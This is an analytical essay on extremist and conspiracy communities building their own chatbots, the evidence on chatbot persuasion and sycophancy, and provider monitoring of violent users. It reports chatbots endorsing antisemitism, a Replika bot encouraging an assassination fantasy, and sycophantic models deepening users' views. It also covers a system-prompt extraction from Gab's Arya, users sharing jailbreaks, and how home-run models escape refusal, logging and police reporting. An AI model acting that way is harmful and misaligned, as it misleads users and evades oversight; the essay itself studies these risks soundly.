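Mike Adams of Natural News sells supplements and emergency supplies to people who distrust doctors and drug companies. In late 2023, he promised them a free chatbot by the end of March 2024. According to the opinion article *How Conspiracy Theorists Found Their AI Soulmate* (Kremidas-Courtney, 2026), he released a model called Neo in 2024, trained on more than 100,000 Natural News articles. The article is inconsistent about whether Adams or his supporters trained it. A successor, Enoch, came out around 1 July 2025, when Adams's broadcasting business claimed that it beat ChatGPT and Grok (Brighteon, 2025).

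Adams gives much larger figures for Enoch. In November 2025, Brighteon's Telegram channel described a model with 12 billion parameters, trained on more than 10,000 books and hundreds of millions of pages. He put the cost at about $2 million plus two years of his own time. These figures come from the seller, but if the cost is accurate, most of the money probably went to staff and documents, since fine-tuning is cheap.

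Enoch's answers sound like Natural News. A sample answer that Brighteon posted describes climate change as a hoax ultimately meant to reduce the human population. Written instructions alone could produce the same answer, but anyone who doubts the training can download Enoch, run it without instructions and see whether its answers still match Adams's views. That makes Enoch the clearest and most easily checked case of a community-tuned model.

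Enoch is also the closest match to the original worry, because it can run offline, where no company can monitor its use. People can use it free on a website, download it, or buy it preinstalled from Above Phone, which sells phones and laptops stripped of Google's software. Above Phone's *Using the Right AI for the Right Job* confirms that its laptops come with Enoch installed. Adams says Enoch produces five or six tokens a second on these devices, so a 300-word answer (about 400 tokens) would take more than a minute.

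It is unclear how many people use these assistants. Futurism, relaying a report by the Australian news site Crikey, could not establish how many had downloaded Neo, though promotional videos had tens of thousands of views. Adams's followers don't seem especially excited. When he reminded them on Telegram in November 2025 that Enoch was free, the post drew 58 thumbs-up, one more than an earlier post about the health benefits of cucumbers. Reactions are a poor measure of use, but a model that had changed his followers' lives would probably have drawn more.

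Adams lost access to mainstream platforms years before he built a chatbot. According to Kremidas-Courtney, Adams moved from platforms such as Google and Facebook to his own services between 2016 and 2022. Facebook banned his sites during the same period, and according to Respectful Insolence, he responded in 2019 with a search engine and a social network resembling Facebook. The bans don't fully explain his services, because he had begun building them earlier. By 2018, Jonathan Jarry of McGill University was describing more than 50 linked websites, a private search engine called Good Gopher and an alternative to Gmail.

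Adams's interest in answering health questions by computer goes back even further. He told his podcast audience that in 2007 or 2008 he had written software to analyse 1,000 scanned books and link nutrients with diseases. Few people used the resulting website, and he concluded that people would rather ask a question in ordinary language than dig through a database. He admitted that his later search engine also had trouble growing. A chatbot solved a problem that had held back his products for fifteen years, so he had a good reason to build one whether or not ChatGPT refused anything.

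Still, he talked about censorship. In the 2023 announcement he accused Google and Bing of having "wiped out the truth" about health, called Wikipedia a tool of the CIA, and said he wanted to make Google "utterly worthless" for medical searches. These are mostly complaints about the information mainstream services give people. In 2026, The Health Ranger described him in *Mike Adams joins David Morgan to discuss AI Superintelligence* as developing AI systems at another site, BrightLearn.ai.

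### Gab's Arya

Andrew Torba, Gab's founder, made his case for a chatbot in January 2023, about two months after ChatGPT appeared. Thalen quotes him in *‘Based AI’* as saying that Gab had experimented with various AI systems over the previous year and found every one "skewed with a liberal/globalist/talmudic/satanic worldview". He wanted one that had no hate speech filters and would not distort "historical and Biblical Truth". Gab released an image generator within weeks. Torba makes a gentler pitch on his podcast, inviting Christians in *Shaping the AI Narrative* to imagine an AI that reflects their values.

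*Navigating Extremism in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Koblentz-Stenzler and Klempner, 2023) reports that Torba spoke of a "monumental" model for the chatbot, built from 744 million Gab posts, probably with the Bible and posts from 4chan's politics board added. Koblentz-Stenzler and Klempner, of the International Institute for Counter-Terrorism (ICT) in Israel, monitored far-right sites from April to July 2023. Gab had not released a language model by then.

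In January 2024, Gab launched a website of chatbot characters. WIRED, in a report excerpted on downes.ca, counted 91 of them, including Hitler, Trump and the Unabomber, Ted Kaczynski. WIRED also prompted Arya, the default chatbot, to reveal its hidden instructions. Arya returned a list that included "You believe the Holocaust narrative is exaggerated" and "You are against vaccines", along with an instruction to believe that climate change is a scam. The list is probably genuine, because it is very specific and several of Gab's characters questioned whether the Holocaust happened, though chatbots sometimes make up instructions when asked for them.

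Arya is therefore at least a persona created through instructions. The evidence that Gab also fine-tuned a model on its users' posts is poor. The Blue Square Alliance claims this in *Gab AI* (2025), published under its earlier name, FCAS, but a few lines later the group writes that there is no public information about how Gab trained its AI. Tech Against Terrorism's *News Mention* quotes the organisation's director, Adam Hadley, calling the chatbots "rudimentary", although he also considered them a real danger for radicalisation and propaganda.

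Gab also seems to sell access to models from companies it claims to oppose. *Gab AI*, an entry in AIcovery's directory of AI tools, describes a single subscription that covers GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek. Directories like this often copy a company's marketing, so the details may be wrong. If the entry is right, some people who pay Gab for an alternative to Silicon Valley are using Silicon Valley's models through Gab's website, much as Janitor AI's users reached OpenAI's.

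The best figures on Arya's use come from X, where Gab let people summon it from 12 July 2025 by tagging its account. FCAS found that within a few weeks, users had tagged it in more than 92,000 posts and it had replied to over 56,000 of them. About a quarter of its posts concerned Jews, antisemitism or Israel. X's own chatbot, Grok, had been tagged in 44 million posts since March, very roughly a hundred times as many per week as Arya.

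FCAS also reports that Arya's posts received 9 million views. That figure may be unreliable, because the same page gives Grok 45 trillion views, or about a million for every post that tagged it, which is hard to believe. These numbers describe X's users, who may have been curious, hostile or joking, so they don't measure how many Gab members rely on Arya. But X let Arya answer strangers in public, which shows that a fringe community's chatbot can reach people outside the community.

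### Uncensored AI and the influencers

The service Uncensored AI has no community of its own. Jason Dick and Troy Weber founded it in Omaha, Nebraska, in February 2023, and it advertises unfiltered answers on controversial topics. In June 2026 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, found conservative influencers using it to support false claims. Thomas and Schumann describe these findings in their Euronews article *Uncensored AI* and add tests of their own.

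One influencer, Sulaiman Ahmed, asked the chatbot who had killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. It blamed Israeli intelligence, a claim for which there is no evidence, and he posted a screenshot. Others shared answers saying that Democrats had rigged the 2020 election or suggesting that the attempts on Trump's life were staged. Ahmed and two of the others had a combined 3.4 million followers on X, though follower counts don't measure how many people saw or believed the posts.

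The influencers were using the chatbot's answers to support their claims. A claim looks like opinion when a partisan makes it in his own name, but it can look like impartial analysis when it comes from a computer. Very few people need to use the chatbot for this to work, because one person with a large following can ask the question and share the answer with followers.

When Euronews asked Uncensored AI whether the Holocaust happened, the chatbot replied that it was a lie. A model that had only lost its refusals, as the name implies, should have explained why the Holocaust is a historical fact. The chatbot also called people who disagreed with it "sheep", which suggests that somebody gave it instructions or trained it on conspiratorial text. Yet it sometimes gave a thoughtful answer to a question it had previously answered with a conspiracy theory. Some variation is normal because models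 usually generate text partly at random, but it means that an influencer can ask several times and post only the answer he likes.

### FuehrerLLM and the imitation Hitlers

FuehrerLLM is the only one of these projects named as a Nazi language model, and it has the thinnest evidence. Sarah Womer, an analyst who specialises in publicly available information, described it in a LinkedIn post in February 2026. Small Wars Journal's *FuehrerLLM* (2026) summarises her findings that the project is at an early stage, aims to promote Nazi ideology, includes a gaming environment and plans involving cryptocurrency, and targets recruits in the United States, Germany and Argentina. An account on X claimed that "FuehrerAI" ran it automatically.

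None of this shows that a working model existed or that anyone used it. The journal interprets the three countries as a sign of deliberate international organising, and the cryptocurrency as protection against losing access to payment services. Both are possible, but one person can name three countries on a website, and many people have launched cryptocurrencies just to sell them.

Chatbots that imitate Hitler are more common and take much less work to make. *Neo-Nazis Deploy AI Apps as New Creative Weapons Against Jews* (Swindle, 2025) reports that the Middle East Media Research Institute (MEMRI), which monitors extremists, had found chatbots with names such as "Fuhrer AI" and "Deep AI Adolf Hitler Chat" that spoke in his style and promoted his ideology. These could easily be existing models instructed to play Hitler. A Hitler chatbot also doesn't have to come from neo-Nazis. An app called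 Hello History offered simulated conversations with historical figures including Hitler and Joseph Goebbels in January 2023, and had more than 10,000 downloads from Google's app store by May, according to MEMRI.

### Talk about building models

Extremists have talked about making their own models since at least 2023, but few of the announcements led to a product that outsiders could find. MEMRI wrote in May 2023 that neo-Nazis and anti-government groups were "developing their own versions" and recruiting engineers, but its article doesn't name any of these versions. Most of its concrete examples are of people using ordinary chatbots or trying to trick them, including a terrorist group's leader who published guerrilla warfare advice from ChatGPT. The article's details need checking, because it also says an Islamic State supporter announced in December 2021 that he had consulted ChatGPT, almost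 a year before ChatGPT was released.

Stalinsky, Purdue and colleagues (2024) argued in *Neo-Nazis And White Supremacists Globally Look To Artificial Intelligence* that deplatforming regularly forces extremists to look for new technology. They describe extremists using AI mainly for propaganda: racist songs, cloned voices, cartoons and translated Hitler speeches. Some came from commercial tools such as the music generator Suno. Although the study is good evidence that neo-Nazis adopt AI early, it only weakly supports the idea that they build their own.

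The ICT researchers found that users of Gab, 4chan and 8chan were enthusiastic about building their own models and swapped instructions for fine-tuning open ones. 8chan's owner, Jim Watkins, said he intended to make a model for the far right, but I don't know of any release.

MEMRI's later monitoring doesn't describe an assistant that the far right built itself. The ready-made models that the far right shared most, such as FreedomGPT and Yannic Kilcher's 4chan model, came from outsiders.

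Many of these users believed they needed their own model because of "Tay's Law", the supposed law that any sufficiently advanced AI will become a white supremacist unless somebody stops it. The name comes from Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began posting Nazi slogans within hours of its release in 2016 because 4chan users had fed it abuse. On this view, refusals prove that the companies are hiding what the machine really thinks, and an uncensored model is valuable because it would prove the movement right.

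The same theory led some people to stay with mainstream models. Koblentz-Stenzler and Klempner found users who urged others to do so, hoping their conversations would enter the training data and push the models to the right. Others shared "jailbreaks", prompts designed to bypass a model's rules. *Navigating Far-Right Extremism in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Koblentz-Stenzler, 2024) also describes networks of fake accounts that posted ChatGPT's apologies for refusing to write offensive content. The people running them apparently hadn't switched models after the refusals or read the output before it was posted.

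Distrust of AI in general may also reduce demand. In research published by GNET, pessimism about generative AI was the largest theme in the Telegram discussions, with 375 instances across 32 channels. More than half of these presented AI as a threat to humanity, often as a surveillance tool for a coming totalitarian state. People who believe this may not want a chatbot from anyone, although a model that runs offline, like Enoch, addresses part of this concern.

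Violent groups have less need to build their own models. Rinaldo Nazzaro of The Base recommended an existing uncensored model to his followers, but 404 Media noted that his posts got little engagement and that there was no evidence of what his followers had done with it. The model wasn't a chatbot, so they couldn't hold a conversation with it. In *AI Extremism*, a report for the research network VOX-Pol, Baele and Brace (2024) argue that different kinds of extremists will take up different uses of AI. That fits the cases so far, in which media owners with an audience made assistants that repeat a doctrine, while the leader of a small violent group wanted a tool that would answer questions.

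### Did refusals cause any of this?

Refusals probably helped motivate Gab's chatbots and Uncensored AI, but they explain little about Enoch. When ChatGPT says that vaccines don't cause autism, it is giving an answer some users dislike, not refusing to answer. If OpenAI removed every refusal, Adams would still want a different model, because ChatGPT would still contradict what he sells.

Gab is the strongest case for the claim that restrictions push fringe communities to build their own models. Torba objected to filters as well as to bias, at a time when conservatives were sharing examples of ChatGPT's refusals. They were angry about the poem about Trump, and about ChatGPT's refusal to utter a racial slur even to prevent an imaginary nuclear war. But Gab was already an alternative platform whose appeal depended on being different from Silicon Valley, so a chatbot was an obvious next product,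 and Torba marketed it on that difference. After Grok's antisemitic posts in 2025, he emailed Gab's users to boast that its chatbot, Arya, was built to do deliberately what Grok had done by mistake.

The founders of Uncensored AI started it within three months of ChatGPT's release and market it entirely on the promise of unfiltered answers. That shows they expected customers to dislike refusals, but not that any fringe community had asked for the service or that the founders shared the influencers' politics. FuehrerLLM's makers' reasons for building it are unknown, though any mainstream assistant would presumably refuse to recruit Nazis.

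Builders' stated motives are weak evidence because claiming to be censored helps sell products, and Adams has used that claim to promote one product after another. Their earlier activities are more informative. Adams and Torba both had an audience, a website and something to sell before they had a chatbot. If refusals were enough to make communities build their own assistants, communities without these things should have built them too, and there is little sign that they have.

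### How many more might there be?

The documented cases are a biased sample because their builders wanted attention. Adams advertises Enoch, Gab put Arya on X, and FuehrerLLM apparently had an account there too. Researchers would find almost no trace of a dozen people sharing a model in a private chat, or of one man running a model on his laptop.

Suppose researchers had a 2% chance of noticing any given private assistant. If there were 50 of them, the chance of noticing none would be 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, so the lack of documented cases would be compatible with dozens of private models. If researchers had a 90% chance of noticing any given public assistant, the chance of missing both of two such assistants would be only 1%. These percentages are invented, and the calculations assume that each discovery is independent, but a lack of documented cases is weaker evidence against private assistants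 than against public ones.

Monitoring groups have probably missed few large assistants for English-speaking neo-Nazis. An assistant with thousands of users has to be promoted somewhere, and groups such as MEMRI have been watching the likely places since 2022 or 2023 and have good reason to publicise what they find. Other movements may have had less scrutiny. Kremidas-Courtney, for example, writes that content from Alex Jones's Infowars is feeding into customised chatbots, but doesn't name one.

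The gap in the evidence matters most for violence, because a hidden model can help one person plan an attack, and having no other users is an advantage for that. A hidden model can't spread a doctrine to a large audience, since the audience has to know that it exists.

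## Can a community's own assistant make its users more extreme?

A chatbot that argues for a conspiracy theory can make undecided people more inclined to believe it after a single conversation. This finding is the best evidence that an assistant such as Gab's Arya or Natural News's Enoch could make its users more extreme, but it comes from ordinary survey participants, not followers of those sites. Those followers may already believe most of what their community's assistant would tell them, so they may be harmed more by no longer using an assistant that disagrees with them.

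### Arya's answers

In July 2026, Dukić and colleagues at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism, compared Arya with nine mainstream systems. Six were general-purpose assistants (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek and Meta's Llama) and three were companion apps (Character.AI, Replika and Nomi).

The researchers played users in conversations about antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants, across three phases of radicalisation. In the "priming" phase, the user was curious or aggrieved but didn't yet hold extremist views. In the "reinforcement" phase, the user was a convinced extremist, and in the "behavioural escalation" phase, the user was an extremist who wanted to act. Two researchers each held a ten-message conversation with each chatbot for every combination of subject and phase, which produced 180 answers per chatbot and 1,800 in all. They scored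 each answer from 1, if it rejected the harmful premise, to 5, if it endorsed or assisted harm.

Arya scored 4 or 5 on 162 of its 180 answers. The mainstream systems did so on 54 of 1,620, or one in 30. Nomi and Gemini accounted for 36 of those 54 answers, and none came from ChatGPT or Claude.

Even users who were merely curious got high-risk answers from Arya, in response to 58 of the 60 priming messages. It often added antisemitic or anti-migrant claims that the researcher hadn't mentioned. It argued against violence and recommended legal means, but this is only partly reassuring, because the researchers labelled 26 of its answers as encouraging people to prepare for war or form vigilante groups, and 45 as steering them towards fringe groups or encouraging them to start one.

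The mainstream systems' average risk score rose from 1.6 for the first answer in a conversation to 2.1 for the tenth. Claude's score didn't rise, but Nomi's rose by 1.5, and in some conversations its early answers rejected extremist claims that its final answers endorsed.

Because researchers played the users, the study measures the chatbots' answers, not changes in users' beliefs. The researchers also knew which chatbot they were questioning and could choose their own follow-up questions, which may have affected the scores but can hardly explain a difference between 90% and 3%. A bigger limitation is that Arya was the only fringe system they tested, so the results may not apply to Enoch.

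### Arguing with undecided people

In 2024 an experiment led by Thomas Costello found that conversations with an AI model could weaken people's belief in conspiracy theories. *Just the Facts* (2026) examined why. Of the changes it tested, only telling the model to persuade people without using factual evidence and arguments substantially reduced the effect.

A dishonest chatbot can invent its facts, however. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with a model that the researchers had told to argue either for or against the theory, and rated their belief again. In the first experiment, the average started at 55. Belief changed by these numbers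 of points:

| Model | Told to argue for the theory | Told to argue against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was the exception. When the researchers told it to argue for a theory, it usually argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points.

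The altered GPT-4o is much like an uncensored model, but it was hardly more persuasive than the standard version, because the standard version almost never refused. A community that wanted a persuasive chatbot could therefore have got one by writing instructions for most of these mainstream models. If other developers made their models behave like GPT-5.2, the community would have more reason to turn to an open-weight model.

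These figures probably overstate what Arya or Enoch does to a typical user. The researchers told the models to persuade, allowed most of them to lie, and chose participants who had room to move in either direction. They also corrected the false claims immediately afterwards, which in the first experiment lowered belief by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. So people can recover from being misled, but the experiments can't show how long the effect lasts without a correction, and Gab is unlikely to provide one.

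The best evidence on how long AI persuasion lasts comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In its experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with 19 models about 707 political issues, for about nine minutes on average. The leading models moved opinions by about 9 to 12 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no such conversation. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people still showed 36% to 42% of the original effect, so a shift of 10 points would have shrunk to about 4. Someone who consults a community's assistant every day would keep renewing the effect, but the experiments didn't test whether repeated conversations add up.

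Reading a 200-word message from the same model had about two-thirds the effect of a conversation with it. Followers of a community like Natural News, which already publishes thousands of articles, have been reading one-sided material for years, so a chatbot that repeats it may add less to its effect than the headline figures suggest.

Fine-tuning a model on a community's texts probably doesn't make it much more persuasive either. Hackenburg and colleagues trained open-weight models to imitate 9,000 successful conversations and found no clear improvement. They got better results by adding a second model that predicted which of at least 12 possible replies would change someone's mind the most. This raised the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to 9, matching a version of GPT-4o. But they had trained the second model on more than 56,000 conversations with measurements of people's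 opinions, and a community is unlikely to have comparable data.

### Does agreement do the same?

A chatbot might also strengthen a belief simply by agreeing with it. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to agree with its users and flatter them.

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics. Brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while a chatbot that challenged them had the opposite effect. People preferred the sycophantic chatbot and considered it unbiased. Its one-sided choice of facts made them more extreme, while its validation made the conversation enjoyable. A community's assistant can offer both, but even a blunt one could make its users more extreme if it left out every inconvenient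 fact.

In a more encouraging study, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people decisions such as how to invest, how much money to give to someone else and which policies to support. Participants stated their initial leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to mention an argument if it supported the person's leaning, but it still told people things they hadn't considered. People who had started on opposite sides ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they did without a chatbot (a standard deviation measures how widely people's choices vary).

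A version instructed to be more sycophantic had a gap of 59 points instead of 29. This weakened the moderating effect, but users' choices were still no further apart than those of people without a chatbot. Most of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected chatbots to drive people apart.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Conlon and Schwardmann report that Rathje and colleagues found no effect on political attitudes from standard models, only from some models explicitly instructed to flatter or disagree. Ordinary sycophancy may therefore do little harm on average, because it comes with useful information. Arya's answers are much more one-sided than a standard model's, so they are less likely to provide that information. The decisions about money are also very different from beliefs about Jews or vaccines.

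The studies' results also seem to conflict on what users want. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants liked the more sycophantic chatbot less, but they compared it with an ordinary chatbot that was already fairly agreeable, whereas Rathje and colleagues offered one that challenged people. Most people probably like a chatbot to agree with them up to a point.

A chatbot's agreement can mislead even someone who reasons carefully. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), participants tried to work out a hidden rule behind sequences of numbers. Ordinary chatbots behaved much like ones told to confirm the participant's guess, and participants who used them became an average of 5.4 points more confident. Random examples that fitted the true rule would have exposed wrong guesses.

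Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief, shows why this happens:

*new odds* = *old odds* × (chance of the evidence if the belief is true) / (chance of the evidence if it is false).

Suppose someone thinks a vaccine is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. They expect 80% of patients' stories to be bad if it is dangerous, and 40% if it is safe. Each bad story chosen at random should then double the odds that it is dangerous, so three should raise them to 8 to 1, or about 89%. But if the assistant shows only bad stories, the person would have seen three of them either way, and the odds should stay even. A person who still arrives at 89% has done the arithmetic correctly but wrongly assumed that the stories were chosen at random.

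### Side effects of fine-tuning

Training on a narrow subject can change a model's answers on others, as when the version of GPT-4.1 trained on right-wing economics played down racial discrimination. In the best-known example, Betley and colleagues (*Emergent Misalignment*, 2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o to write computer code with hidden security flaws. The model then sometimes answered unrelated questions by praising the idea of AI enslaving humans or giving dangerous advice, and it did so about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions. It didn't do this when the training examples said that someone needed the flawed code for a security class, so the code's apparent purpose mattered as well as the code itself.

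The persuasion experiments point to another side effect, lower accuracy. Even when the task was to argue against conspiracy theories, 11.8% of the checkable claims made by GPT-4o without safeguards were false, compared with 4.5% for the standard version. These figures come from separate experiments, so the comparison is rough. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that methods that made models more persuasive generally made them less accurate.

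None of these experiments used a community's own model. With Enoch, it would also be hard to tell a side effect from ordinary training, because Natural News publishes on many subjects besides health.

### Losing an assistant that disagrees

A community's assistant can harm users through what it tells them, and also by replacing a mainstream assistant. A user who stops asking a mainstream assistant about politics or health loses answers that might have changed their mind.

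In the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, undecided people's belief in a theory rose 13.6 points after a conversation with a chatbot that argued for it and fell 12.1 points after one with a chatbot that argued against it. The 25.7-point difference is roughly the most that switching assistants could change someone's belief in one conversation with those models. For someone who would otherwise not have discussed the theory with any chatbot, the relevant figure is 13.6 points.

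Mainstream assistants don't always disagree with users. In the ISD study, they challenged the researcher in about 55% of their answers and accepted the harmful premise without question in about 20%. *Just Asking Questions* (FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues, 2026) reports an earlier audit, from late 2024, which tested seven chatbots on nine conspiracy theories. The chatbots pushed back most firmly on racist theories and on theories about national traumas such as 9/11, and less consistently on others.

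Outright refusals to engage were rare in the ISD study, at 34 of the 1,800 answers. Someone who leaves a mainstream assistant over an occasional refusal also loses the much larger number of answers in which it would have argued back.

An assistant that argues against conspiracy theories can help even while an event is still in the news. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) found that conversations with an AI model weakened conspiracy beliefs about Charlie Kirk's killing, which Uncensored AI blamed on Israeli intelligence, and some of the effect persisted at a follow-up. But the conversations didn't make people less inclined to believe conspiracy theories about a later mass shooting, so people would probably need to keep talking to an assistant that disagreed with them.

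For people who keep both assistants, the effect on their views depends on which one they ask about the doctrine. A man who asks only Enoch about vaccines no longer gets answers from ChatGPT that contradict the doctrine, even if he still uses ChatGPT for other things.

### Committed members

People who already believe a doctrine have less room to become more convinced. Someone who rates their belief in a conspiracy theory at 95 out of 100 can rise by at most five points but could fall by many more. For committed members, losing an assistant that disagrees with them could therefore matter more than gaining one that agrees. This depends on whether they would have listened to ChatGPT on the subject, and many of Gab's users already considered ChatGPT a liberal propaganda tool.

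Committed members can still become more extreme in other ways. They may adopt new beliefs. In experiments by Costello and colleagues, a chatbot that argued for one conspiracy theory also raised belief in others it hadn't discussed. An anti-vaccine follower with no strong opinion about Jews could therefore become antisemitic. Committed members may also become more willing to act. In the ISD study, 51 of Arya's high-risk answers encouraged some form of political action, most of which would be legal.

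Surveying Arya's users wouldn't show whether it makes people more extreme, because people with extreme views are more likely to choose it. A good test would randomly assign some willing members to use the assistant for several months and compare them with members who didn't. This would be hard to do ethically, since it would mean giving people a tool that researchers expected to mislead them. Correcting participants after every conversation, as Costello and colleagues did, would interfere with the cumulative effect that a long test is meant to measure.

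### Newcomers

Undecided people could change their views much more, but they are less likely to come across a community's assistant because most have no reason to visit Gab or download Enoch.

These assistants are easier to reach than they used to be. Gab's AI app appeared in Apple's and Google's app stores in February 2026, according to Dukić and colleagues, even though both stores had banned Gab's social media app in 2017. X users could also summon Arya in public, and influencers have shared screenshots of Uncensored AI's answers with millions of followers. If reading a message has about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation, a screenshot could persuade people who never open the chatbot. One short answer would probably have less effect than the 200-word messages in the experiment, though.

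People who become convinced may not pass the belief on. In the last of their four experiments, Costello and colleagues asked participants to write a social media post before and after the conversation, and to rate how likely they would be to share it. When the AI argued against a conspiracy theory, the share of people willing to post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points. When it argued for the theory, that share rose by 8.8 points at most, which wasn't statistically significant. People may worry about looking foolish if they post a claim they have only just accepted. That worry would be weaker on Gab, where the audience already agrees.

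### The case that mainstream chatbots matter more

Jonathan Hall was the UK's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation until November 2026. In *The Terrorism Acts in 2023*, Hall (2025) predicted that extremists would be far more likely to make new kinds of propaganda with powerful general models than with purpose-built ones. He called radicalisation by chatbot the most difficult legal problem in the field, but said he knew of no chatbot designed for terrorist radicalisation.

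Dukić and colleagues cite Hall for a broader claim, that mainstream models may pose a greater risk of radicalisation than "terrorist chatbots". They reason that lonely or angry people already use mainstream services every day. The main example is Jaswant Singh Chail, who went to Windsor Castle in 2021 with a crossbow to kill the Queen. He had exchanged about 5,000 messages with a chatbot on Replika, which he regarded as his girlfriend and an angel. The chatbot, which no extremist group had built, had encouraged his fantasy of being an assassin.

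Allen (2025), in *Could Chatbots Seduce Us into Extremism?*, largely accepts Hall's warning about terrorist chatbots but calls them "more a spectre than a reality". As of December 2025, he considered Chail's the only confirmed case of a chatbot helping to radicalise someone towards political violence. Chail had mental health problems, so the case is a poor guide to ordinary users. Allen points out that people would have to find a terrorist chatbot themselves unless its makers could get it to seek them out. He still thinks governments should prepare, because criminals have already made chatbots for fraud and open models are getting easier to adapt.

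The line between mainstream and purpose-built assistants isn't always clear. Hall tested a Character.AI chatbot that posed as an Islamic State commander and tried to recruit him. Allen suspects that its creator meant it as a joke. The creator had only instructed a chatbot on a popular service to play an extremist, but that persona could reach a mainstream app's users.

Varga (2026), in *The Counterterrorism Blind Spot*, goes further than Hall and argues that ordinary chatbots can radicalise people without anyone intending it. He suggests that months of agreement can make extreme ideas seem normal, and that users come to see the chatbot's ideas as their own. This would make the beliefs harder to challenge, because there is no preacher or website to discredit. He acknowledges that the evidence doesn't prove a single causal pathway. In most of the attacks he lists, the attackers used chatbots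 mainly to get information. Varga runs a company whose software monitors conversations with chatbots, so he has a commercial interest in the problem.

In the ISD study, Arya gave high-risk answers 27 times as often as the mainstream systems did on average. At those rates, mainstream chatbots would give more of these answers in total if people had more than about 27 times as many conversations of this kind with them. People quite likely do, since ChatGPT alone had 900 million weekly users by February 2026. However, ChatGPT gave no high-risk answers in the study, and the mainstream average of one in 30 counts every system equally, however many people use it. The mainstream total would therefore depend mostly on how often people discuss extremist ideas with services like Gemini and Nomi.

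Hall's position is therefore plausible if the concern is how many people get a dangerous answer. But Arya is much worse for an individual user, because it gives bad answers about Jews nearly every time. Someone who gets a bad answer from Gemini will probably get a better one the next time they ask.

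## What is lost when violent users leave services that refuse and keep watch?

When a violent person moves from a mainstream assistant to an altered model on their own computer, the police lose a possible source of warning and the person gets a model that refuses almost nothing. The loss is smaller than it seems, because mainstream assistants also answer many dangerous questions, and their developers don't always tell the police about users who worry them.

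### What a provider can do

The company that runs an assistant can hinder an attack in four ways. It can train the model to refuse, so that the user has to look elsewhere for help. It can keep a record of the conversation, which its staff can review and the police can later use as evidence. It can close the account, which interrupts the planning, and it can alert the police before the attack.

Someone who runs an altered model at home avoids all of this. A company that offers an uncensored model on its website could still keep records and report people, even if it advertises that its chatbot never refuses.

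| | Mainstream assistant | Uncensored chatbot on a website | Altered model at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | Often, but unevenly | Rarely | Rarely |
| Keeps a record | Yes | Possibly | Only on the user's computer, if at all |
| Can close the account | Yes, but the user may open another | Yes | There is no account |
| Can alert the police | Yes | Yes | Nobody is watching |

A chat history on a home computer can still become evidence, but the police have to suspect its owner before they can seize it.

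### When monitoring works and when it fails

According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, most enforcement, including bans for violence, involves only OpenAI and the user. Staff investigate a small number of more serious cases in depth, and OpenAI notifies the police when a conversation indicates an "imminent and credible risk" of harm to others.

OpenAI made more than 200 such reports between July and September 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). The company didn't disclose how many concerned extremism, how many led to an arrest or how the total compares with earlier quarters. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users in February, so OpenAI made roughly one report for every 4.5 million of them.

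OpenAI says the reports help disrupt violent plots, and linked to two news stories in support. In one, police in Brazil arrested a farmer suspected of discussing with ChatGPT, over two months, plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI had told the FBI, which passed the information on. The farmer denies guilt, and his lawyer complains that OpenAI gave investigators his messages without ChatGPT's replies.

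The other story concerns a stalking case in Florida, apparently the one covered in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Flags Former Goldman Sachs Analyst's ChatGPT Murder Threats* (2026), in which a financial analyst told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend. The South Korean journalist 박 (2026) reported in *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* that he pleaded guilty and got eight years' probation, and that his lawyer said he owned no guns. Monitoring may have saved lives in both cases, but both involved threats to a relative or former partner, so they are only indirect evidence that monitoring would expose an extremist plot.

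Brinsa (2026), a commentator on chatbot failures, writes in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* that Anthropic reported two conversations with Claude to the police within six weeks. One of the users had allegedly threatened Anthropic's chief executive. Brinsa points out that Anthropic hasn't published its threshold for reporting people.

Monitoring identified the Tumbler Ridge shooter in Canada months before the attack but didn't prevent it. In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged the user's ChatGPT account, staff reviewed it, and OpenAI banned it. The company didn't tell the police because it saw no "credible and imminent planning", its vice-president O'Leary (2026) wrote in a letter to Canadian ministers. The Next Web (2026) reports that OpenAI had overruled employees who recommended telling the police. On 10 February 2026 the user, who was 18, killed two relatives at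 home and then five children and a teacher at a school, according to the German broadcaster DW.

O'Leary also disclosed that the killer had used a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI discovered only after the killer's name became public. The killer apparently returned to ChatGPT after being banned, which is the easiest response to a ban and doesn't require an uncensored model. OpenAI has since loosened its criteria for reporting users, so a user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack to be reported. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would now report the original account.

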